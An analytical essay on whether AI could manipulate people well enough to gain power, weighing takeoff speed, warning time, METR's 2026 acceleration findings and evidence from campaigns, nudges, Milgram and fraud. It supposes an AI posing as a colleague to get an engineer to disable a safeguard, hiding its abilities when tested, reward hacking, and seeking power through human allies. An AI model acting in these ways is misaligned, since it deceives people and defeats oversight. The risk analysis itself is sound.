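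Our defences also evolved when people met speakers face to face and usually knew their reputations and interests. A chatbot offers few of these cues. Similarly, people evolved to like sugar and fat for good reasons, but manufacturers still made snacks that many people find hard to stop eating. The weakness already existed, but nobody could exploit it fully until someone made the right product.

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives another example while setting out the view he opposes. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution has no direct path to one. However, listeners have been evolving alongside persuaders, whereas nothing was evolving to slow motorcycles down. A short phrase that works on everyone therefore seems very unlikely. Evolution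 gives much less reassurance about a machine that people have relied on for years.

### Intelligence and power over other people

Cegłowski's best-known objection is that great intelligence does not guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, however much feline psychology he studied, and that an AI on a server would also have to rely on talking to get what it wanted. Having a body might not be enough either. Albert Einstein would have had to use force on his cat, which might have resisted successfully, and the Australian army failed to defeat emus with machine guns in the 1930s. Barak and Edelman are sceptical about social manipulation for a similar reason, citing the difficulty of persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy.

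These comparisons underrate language. Unlike a cat, a person can be bribed, threatened or given instructions by a stranger on another continent. Cegłowski also doubts that a far more intelligent entity could think like a human, any more than we can think like a cat. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and we have no similar record of how cats think. Ordinary owners also do get cats into carriers, usually by shutting the door and putting food inside, and controlling people's surroundings may likewise work better than arguing with them.

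Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses a wider range of evidence to argue that greater intelligence need not bring dominance. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is a useful advantage but far from domination. She answers the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much by citing chess, where the best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart and perhaps 400 to 2,800 points separate amateur play from random moves. The human range is therefore fairly wide, but chess programs have surpassed it, so we can infer little from its width about what lies above.

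Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that skill, and they do not. They cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 6.7, and members of parliament 6.4, yet those executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. But in the same data, chief executives' average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in medium-sized firms and 6.7 in the largest. Intelligence therefore seems to go with success at leading people, even if much else matters too. The test also measured general cognitive skill rather than skill at influencing others, and developers could train an AI to influence people.

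Barak and Edelman nevertheless expect AI to surpass current human performance in marketing. This is compatible with their doubts about social manipulation, because most marketing steers people between products they might reasonably buy anyway. That is much easier than getting someone to act against their interests.

Grace also argues that people owe most of their power to society rather than to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI without money, legal rights or anyone's trust would therefore be at a serious disadvantage. But persuasion is one way to get all of these, and it becomes more valuable if power depends mostly on what others are willing to grant.

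Grace recognises this in one of her scenarios, where AIs cannot own property or vote and people generally distrust them, but they are very persuasive speakers. There is a constant risk that people will hand them power because the AIs claim to be an oppressed minority who suffer. The main safeguard is that people widely understand what the AIs want to do with the power.

She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement above human ability in general, but is not sure. If there is little, she thinks, people may be only slightly easier to manipulate than we have already found, and better advertisements will soon meet "much better immune responses". In a contest, a superior AI could still beat people, but when both sides have similar AI, much of the advantage cancels out. Barak and Edelman similarly compare a scheming AI with people who have AI tools of their own. Such tools protect an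 engineer only if they are independent of the AI trying to manipulate him, because asking a model to check its own message would do little good.

Cegłowski argues that people can reject an argument without finding a flaw in it. Suppose visitors in strange robes spend an hour arguing that a UFO is coming, and you can't refute them. You can still refuse to join them, because everything else about them suggests a cult. He credits Scott Alexander, who noticed that as a young man he had believed one alternative history after another, although they contradicted each other, and concluded that he should not trust his own feeling of being convinced. People who follow this rule are hard to talk into anything bizarre, however clever the speaker. The rule protects them much less against a request that looks routine or an adviser they have good reason to trust.

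### A prediction that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor have made one of the few specific predictions on the sceptical side. In their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they view AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2025). In a later guide to the essay, they repeat its prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They add that this applies particularly to teams of humans, especially teams with simple automated tools.

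This claim is much narrower than a prediction that AI will never be superhuman at persuasion. It doesn't cover changing someone's opinion about taxes, talking someone out of a conspiracy theory or selling a product the buyer will be glad to have. It would also still hold if AI were far better at persuasion than an untrained person and slightly better than a trained one.

The guide explains the reasoning mostly through forecasting. In chess, vast computation gives a machine a decisive advantage, but Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting has a simpler structure, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost everything out of the available data. Persuasion might be similar if the outcome depends mainly on what the listener already wants and believes, and if a competent persuader can find most of the arguments that would work.

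They say that Alexander's evolutionary objection misses their point, because they do not think biology sets the limits of human ability. In their view, people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve. This is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use the latest AI, the AI can hardly ever outperform the team by much. A fair test would have to settle in advance what counts as a simple tool. It might allow a search engine and a spreadsheet, but not a language model that writes the messages.

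In such a test, the AI and the trained team would try to persuade similar people, with the same information, time and means of contact. Researchers would then count how many people did something that left them worse off by their own standards. If the team succeeded with 10 per cent and the AI with 20 per cent, and other researchers got similar results, the prediction would be wrong on any ordinary reading of "meaningfully". A result of 10 against 11 per cent would not refute it. Since researchers cannot cause participants serious harm, they would probably have to use small sums of money, and the result might not apply to an engineer risking his career. Experiments that measure only changes of opinion are even weaker evidence, whatever their results.

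Even if the sceptics are right about these limits, AI could be a dangerous manipulator. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* assumes that an AI could not manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist, and it rules out advanced nanotechnology and runaway self-improvement. It still finds plenty of risk in an AI's speed, memory and planning.

### Judging a proposed strategy

Nintil also objects to scenarios that leave the AI's method blank. The air-conditioner example, Nintil argues, works only if people do not know the relevant physics. Since we roughly know the laws of physics and some social science, it is "exceedingly unlikely" that big regularities are still waiting for someone to exploit them in unexpected ways. This is more convincing about machines than about people, but it is fair to ask for details. Taken together, the sceptics' objections suggest four questions about any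 proposed manipulation:

1. By what mechanism would it work on a person?
2. Where would the AI get the feedback to discover and refine it?
3. What access would it need, to whom and for how long?
4. What would the targets, and the people around them, do in response?

Nintil quotes a scenario from Alexander in which a superintelligence finds a pattern of buzzes and hums that stops conscious thought, so that anyone who hears it will do whatever the AI asks. The AI could easily reach people by phone. But there is no known mechanism for making people obedient with a sound, and the AI would probably have to test many sounds on many listeners. The first few people to fall into a trance would attract attention, and others could then stop answering the phone.

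A scenario of Yudkowsky's, also quoted there, holds up much better against this argument. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone who does not know it is an AI to mix them. The AI needs only money and an internet connection to hire a stranger for an odd job. This takes no new psychology and very little practice, and the stranger has no obvious reason to raise the alarm. The next step, in which the proteins are supposed to build a microscopic factory, is doubtful. The plea from oppressed AIs in Grace's scenario also relies on a familiar kind of persuasion, and chatbots could refine it in ordinary conversations, though its success would depend mainly on how people responded.

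Asking for a mechanism is the least fair of these tests to those who believe in unforeseen strategies. People in the 10th century would have wrongly rejected the air conditioner because no one could explain how it would work. A scenario without a mechanism is less likely, but not impossible. A lack of feedback or of access to people counts more heavily against a scenario, because the AI would have to find even an unknown weakness, and reach the people who have it, before it could do harm.

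## The sceptics' second argument: abilities grow gradually, so people get warning

People are more likely to foresee a manipulation if they have already seen something like it. Suppose an AI can get an engineer to disable a safeguard by posing for several weeks as a colleague in trouble. If AI has improved in small steps, earlier systems will probably have tried something similar and done it badly, for example by muddling names or asking for the favour too soon, and some of their targets will have complained. By the time a system can do it well, the engineer's employer may have a rule about such requests. If AI had instead improved suddenly, in a "hard takeoff", the system would be no more skilful, but nobody would have seen a clumsy attempt first.

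This argument sets no limit on how persuasive AI could become, but it assumes that weaker forms of manipulation will appear first where people can see them, that someone will recognise them, and that a defence will be ready before the stronger forms arrive. Most of the debate about takeoff has been about whether the weaker forms would come first. The argument is less secure on whether people would recognise them and respond in time.

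### Many small insights, shared among rivals

The opening chapters of Hanson and Yudkowsky describe an imaginary company, UberTool, whose business plan Hanson asked readers to judge as investors. UberTool would use each of its tools to improve the others, keep the main improvements to itself, and stay hidden until it could dominate most industries. Hanson thought the idea of an AI secretly improving itself until it could take over the world was much the same, and asked why anyone should find it more reasonable.

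The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought Engelbart had the key ideas, but argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use them.

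If manipulation is like this, it combines several skills. The AI that fools the engineer has to remember what he said a month ago, judge when he is tired, keep a false identity consistent and know how his employer handles complaints. Different companies would probably develop these skills at different times, for sales, customer service or companionship, and people would have met most of them before any one system had them all.

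Hanson also argued that the best competitor gets less far ahead when competitors can find out about each other's work, follow shared standards and depend on each other for supplies. He thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry had less lopsided results than the origin of life, in which one form seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. Close competition would also help protect people from manipulation. If several companies have systems almost as good as the best one, many more people will have seen what such systems can do, and defenders will have comparable AI to help them.

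Yudkowsky accepted the factors on Hanson's list but gave most weight to cumulative advantage and to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own work. He thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse made Engelbart's team slightly quicker, whereas an AI that improves its own design also gets better at designing.

Hanson's case has a further gap when applied to manipulation. His list includes "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, and he expected it to widen the leader's advantage. An undiscovered weak point in human psychology could be lumpy in this way, since one discovery might give an AI most of the benefit. His argument is therefore stronger against the possibility of a system that is superior at every part of manipulation than against the possibility of one that has found a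 single new trick.

### The slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave a more general reason to expect warning. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. He argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would bring.

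In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be a time of upheaval, and weaker systems would already have changed the world by the time people met the most dangerous ones.

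His reasoning does not cover every case. A password that is almost right is useless, and a message that worked only when every word was right would give no warning, though an AI would also have trouble finding it. When an AI can improve a trick gradually, people have a chance to see it improving. The exception would be a trick that an AI worked out in theory, from facts about the mind that people do not know, and got right almost at the first attempt.

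Progress can also be gradual and still too fast. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, writes that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous, but nobody should want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole likelier to go well but is not unambiguously safer.

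Christiano does not think that gradual progress removes the risk. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three lectures, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems would be in control and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he hopes they will take more care. He expects AI to have advantages over people in politics and persuasion, among other things.

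Paul Christiano has also shortened his forecasts. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He says the most obvious way he has been wrong is that things moved far faster than he expected. A rise that took one year would be on the border between a hard and a gradual takeoff.

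Christiano believes much of the warning has already come. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he described a surge of mathematical results by AI in October 2026 as "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. But he doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

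### How much time a defence needs

The value of a warning depends on how quickly ability grows compared with how long people take to build a defence. If ability doubles every D months and a defence takes L months from the first warning, then by the time the defence is ready ability has grown by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that a defence takes six months and that a trick becomes dangerous when it is 100 times as strong as the version people first noticed.

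| Ability doubles every | Growth by the time the defence is ready | Time from first warning to danger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 1 week | 2^26, or about 67 million-fold | 6.6 weeks |

If abilities double every four months, people would finish the defence almost two years before the danger arrives, but if they double every week, people would finish it more than four months too late. With weekly doublings, they would have to finish it in about ten days to limit growth in the meantime to 2.8-fold.

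The main assumption is that manipulative ability can be measured on a scale where "twice as much" means something. One possible scale is the odds of success. A trick that works on 1 person in 100 has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 2.8 makes the trick work on about 1 person in 36, and multiplying them by 67 million makes it work on all but one or two people in a million. The arithmetic alone is not a good reason to believe the second result, since any ceiling on persuasion would stop the growth much earlier. No one has measured how often manipulative ability doubles or shown that it grows at a steady rate.

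The example also assumes that people notice the first weak version at once and that a defence designed against it still works against a stronger one. Those who doubt people would get a useful warning reject both assumptions.

### How a warning could fail

A company may receive a report of weak manipulation and mistake it for something else. If each target has only a 1 per cent chance of recognising and reporting what happened, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one report. But a company with millions of users gets many complaints, and its staff might file this one as a malfunction. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may be an early warning that many people took for a minor fault.

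The 300 attempts also require people outside the company to be using the system. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three models that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, finished training between July and October 2026 and used internally without releasing them. Suppose ability doubled every four months inside a company that released one model a year. The public would see an eightfold jump with each release, even though ability had grown steadily. The engineer who looks after the company's safeguards would get more warning than a voter or a minister, because he would have worked with the models in between, but he would also be the first person an unreleased model could manipulate.

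Even a warning that people understand may not prepare them for the next trick. A rule about colleagues in trouble does not help against an AI that poses as an auditor. Christiano says that when developers penalise models for cheating in training, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Something similar could happen if developers penalised the manipulations they caught. Broader defences, such as requiring two people to approve any change to a safeguard, hold up better. Organisations could adopt such rules without any warning, but a history of failed manipulations is perhaps most useful for persuading them to do so.

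The most serious reply is that an AI might hide an ability. A system that could detect when its developers were testing it could appear no more persuasive than its predecessors until it had an opportunity worth taking. Its ability would have grown gradually, but observers would see no improvement until a sudden jump.

Gradualists can answer that hiding an ability is itself an ability, and that the first systems to try it would do it badly, so developers would catch some of them. If several companies had systems of similar strength, all the systems would have to hide their abilities, because any one that didn't would alert everyone.

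This answer is good up to a point, but the evidence becomes harder to interpret once developers start correcting what they catch. If they penalise concealment and then find fewer cases, the models may have become more honest or better at concealment. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for humans to follow. Developers would then rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, and someone would have to be sure that the reviewing systems were not concealing anything.

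### How quickly AI was improving in late 2026

Some gradualists say what would change their minds. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote, Narayanan defends his view of AI "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

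The most detailed evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that most of the current speed-up probably came from using AI in research.

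These figures are less certain than they appear. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying that its best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

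Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building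 its successors and that the industry should slow down.

A twofold speed-up is far short of a hard takeoff. If it applied to manipulation, it would shorten a doubling time of four months to two, and in the illustration above a six-month defence would still arrive in time. The greater worry is that the speed-up will compound. Suppose that the next year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, takes six months, the one after that takes three, the next takes one and a half, and so on. However many of these steps follow, the total time never reaches 12 months.

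Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of progress would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats an AI's capability as the product of the compute used in training and the efficiency that researchers add through better methods. If the growth of compute has not changed, efficiency must be growing two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so the effective labour must have grown by

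2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.

She raises this to roughly 10, with much uncertainty, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner. The calculation can support either side. AI may already be giving research labour a huge and growing boost, which makes further acceleration plausible. But if ten times the labour only doubles progress, limited compute and harder problems are holding research back a lot. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view changed several times during the assessment.

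It is also unclear how much of this applies to manipulation, because METR measured tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures since 2024, but cautions that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Manipulating someone is such a task, and research can't remove all the time it takes. An AI that needs six weeks to win an engineer's trust also needs six weeks to find out whether its approach worked, unless it can learn this from records or simulations. AI Impacts' study of past technologies provides separate evidence about how often sudden jumps interrupt steady progress.

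The year's events also tested whether people act on a warning. Anthropic had set thresholds for when AI was dramatically speeding up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Hanson had expected leaks between rivals to keep any one of them from getting far ahead, but Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent such leaks.

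Later that month OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed the measure as a way to pace development, as thezvi reports. Regular figures of this kind would help outsiders see a general acceleration coming. Outsiders could not use them to tell whether a model had become better at manipulating people, because perplexity does not measure how people respond to what a model writes.

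## How far human persuaders have moved people

The record of people influencing one another shows what has already worked, and researchers have measured some of the results. An AI with the same skill and access could presumably do as much. The record can't show how far a more capable persuader could go, because every persuader in it was human. The evidence also seems to conflict, since professional campaigners barely change how strangers vote, while swindlers persuade people to hand over their life savings.

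### Campaigns and voters

American election campaigns spend heavily on persuading strangers, and researchers can measure the effect by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine new studies of their own. Their best guess was that contact or advertising in the last two months before a general election persuades about 1 voter in 800. They thought the evidence could support a figure of at most 1 in 175.

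The researchers ran their own studies with an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It first recruited voters for an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, and the voters they had reached answered further surveys. Across all the studies of personal contact close to a general election, including these, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval -0.50 to 1.66).

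The canvassers did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, raising support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In the 2016 Ohio Senate race, their late-summer visits raised support by about 6 points at first, but the effect was gone by election day. Kalla and Broockman explain the difference mainly by party labels. In a general election, most voters can learn what they want to know from the label, and by autumn they have heard both sides. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose.

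An engineer with a firm rule against disabling a safeguard is like the general-election voter, because he already has an answer and his colleagues will remind him of it. He is more like the primary voter if the AI asks for something the rule does not clearly cover. The effect in Ohio faded, but that is less reassuring here, because a campaign needs its effect to last until election day, while the AI needs the engineer to give in only once.

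Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that most messages fail to persuade because people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a motive to mislead them. When in doubt, they tend to keep their own view, so they reject true messages more often than they accept false ones. Mercier accepts that strange rumours spread, but says that few believers act on them. In 2016 many Americans claimed to believe that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle, but others left one-star reviews, which suggests they did not really think children were captive in the building.

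This is a good reason not to assume that people who say they have changed their minds will act differently. But Mercier's argument is strongest for messages from strangers and mass propaganda, and weaker for trusted advisers and requests that look routine.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. If such small changes reliably altered behaviour, human judgement would have many weak points that are easy to exploit.

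Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies covering over 2 million people. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary:

d = (average with nudge - average without nudge) / standard deviation.

The average effect size (d) of the nudges was 0.45 as first published and 0.43 in the corrected version. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67 per cent of people who received no nudge.

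However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used statistical models to allow for the missing studies, and the average effect fell to 0.04. At that size, the average nudged person would be ahead of only about 52 per cent of people who were not nudged. The title slightly overstates the results. When the analysis used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, and the data favoured some effect over none by about three to one, which is weak evidence.

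A low average can also hide nudges that work well. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumes true effects follow a bell curve. With an average near zero, this implies almost as many harmful nudges as helpful ones, although 91 per cent of the observed effects were positive. Alternatively, most nudges may do very little and a few may do a lot. Using Maier and colleagues' model, Replication Index estimates an average d of 0.26 for nudges with positive true effects.

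That figure is less impressive than it looks. If true effects form a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the average of the positive half is

σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

In the model, the standard deviation of effects across nudges (σ) is about 0.3, so the nudges with positive effects would average about 0.24 even if the average effect of all nudges were zero. This variation is useful only to someone who can find out which nudges work, and an AI able to test thousands of them might be able to do that.

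DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. These 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In an earlier version of the paper, they also asked people to predict the government results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right, apparently because experience had taught them how little most nudges do.

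The kind of nudge also seems to matter. In the analysis by Maier and colleagues, nudges that only gave people information had a corrected average effect of 0.00. The figure for nudges that rearranged the options was 0.12, or 0.23 with the most precise estimates, though both figures are very uncertain. One of the largest effects involved no persuasion. A cafeteria served bigger portions on some days, and customers ate more, with a d of about 0.80 for the calories in the whole meal, according to Replication Index. But *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. That makes nudges a poor model for getting someone to act against their own interests.

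### Obedience and fraud

The best-known evidence that ordinary people can be led into doing serious harm comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In his study, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks, which were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 per cent of his volunteers were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in the most similar version of Milgram's experiment.

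Later work in Milgram's archive has weakened the usual interpretation. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than those who did not. The famous figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger when told to. But a volunteer who thought a respectable university would never allow real harm was relying on someone else to have made the procedure safe, and an engineer might disable a safeguard for the same reason.

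Milgram also found that small changes in the situation greatly affected how many volunteers obeyed. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth continued to the highest shock. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. An AI would usually have to work from a distance, as the experimenter did by telephone, and among people who might object.

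Swindlers can defraud people from a distance. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints for 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Some of these crimes involved hacking rather than persuasion, and many victims never report their losses. The closest category to the engineer's case is business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier and asks an employee to send money. It accounted for 21,442 complaints and losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These employees were doing their jobs, and many presumably knew such frauds existed.

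The FBI's figures do not show how many people ignored the same approach. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012 that an absurd opening story can help a swindler, because sceptical people drop out at once and leave only the most likely victims. Swindlers could therefore take billions of dollars even with a very low success rate. The losses do show that a persuader who can approach enough people will find some who can be talked into ruinous decisions.

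### Cults and political leaders

In 1978 more than 900 members of Jim Jones's Peoples Temple died at Jonestown, its settlement in Guyana, most of them after drinking poison. Many had followed Jones for years and had moved with him to a remote place with armed guards. About a third of the dead were children, who did not choose to die, so their deaths were murder. Jonestown is therefore weak evidence that a skilled manipulator can remake anyone's mind, although cults are often taken as proof of this.

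Recruitment gives a better idea of how people in general respond. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied over 1,000 people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Although they were interested enough to attend, about 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also concedes that converts are hard to win, because adults already have competing beliefs, and says that religions have grown largely through births, conquest and adoption by rulers. It adds that an AI could try to influence children if adults proved too hard to persuade.

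The essay's main argument is that an AI would not need to be much better than the best human persuaders. Lenin and Hitler gained control of large states, so an AI could do the same through a human ally, or several at once, giving more support to those who made progress. In response to the objection that such rulers still had to work within limits, the essay argues that twentieth-century dictators could order the building of whatever weapons and infrastructure they needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb.

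A harder objection is that these leaders depended on circumstances. Hitler's party won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. Peter Selb and Simon Munzert (2018) compared places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he did not, and found that his speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote, except in the short presidential run-off campaign of 1932. He became chancellor in 1933 because conservative politicians around President Hindenburg thought they could control him. Lenin's Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in late 1917, weeks after they seized the capital by force. Both men persuaded their followers, but neither persuaded a majority of the country to give him power.

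*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that seizing an opportunity is itself a skill, and that an AI could wait for a crisis or help to cause one. Supporting many allies would also reduce its dependence on luck. If each of n allies had an independent probability p of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 - (1 - p)^n.

With p at 1 in 1,000, the AI would need 693 allies for an even chance of success, but only if their chances were independent, and they would not be. If nobody could take power without a severe crisis, and the chance of one in the next ten years were 10 per cent, no number of allies could raise the chance of success in that time above 10 per cent unless the AI could cause the crisis. Hundreds of ambitious people getting help from the same source would also be hard to hide, and many would be rivals.

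The leaders' need for allies may be less of an obstacle. A commenter on the essay imagines an AI bringing together five fairly able people with different skills, who trust each other because they all trust the AI. The AI would not have to be a mastermind or a great orator. This seems more plausible than a single AI-backed dictator because it requires only a few willing people, but it doesn't explain how five people would overcome everyone who resisted them.

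The historical cases show that a person can gain enormous power without superhuman persuasion. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could do it on purpose, because people forget the thousands who tried and failed.

### Small averages and large exceptions

Most of this evidence is consistent once we consider whom the persuader was trying to move. An average of 1 voter persuaded per 800 visits could mean that every voter has the same tiny chance of changing their mind, or that 1 voter in 100 has a 12.5 per cent chance and the rest have none. In the second case, a campaign that could identify the persuadable voters would win over, on average, 1 in 8 of those it visited.

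Campaigns have had some success at finding and targeting persuadable voters. The organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran early experiments to find which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition. This evidence is weaker than that from their experiments, because the campaign did not choose at random whom to visit in the later stage. They also warn that such exceptions could be flukes. The early experiments took a large organisation to run, but an AI that already talks to millions of people could do something similar far more cheaply.

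Choosing the most persuadable people would suit an AI that wanted money, votes or a few loyal helpers, but not one that had to win over a particular engineer. Time may make more difference in his case. Kalla and Broockman mostly measured the effect of a single conversation, whereas romance and investment swindlers often spend weeks or months winning a victim's trust. A human swindler can't do this with everyone. If a long deception costs c in labour and brings in G when it works, it pays only when the probability of success is greater than

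c/G.

A swindler who stands to gain $20,000 from a target and spends $1,000 on labour needs a better than 5 per cent chance of success to make a profit. If an AI could do the same work for $1, any chance better than 1 in 20,000 would be enough. It could then spend months on people whom human swindlers give up on, though the lower cost would not make those people more gullible.

People would already trust an AI they consult every day, so it would not have to approach them as a stranger. In the AI-box role-plays, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. Some gatekeepers gave in, but most of the transcripts are unpublished, so the results are weak evidence.

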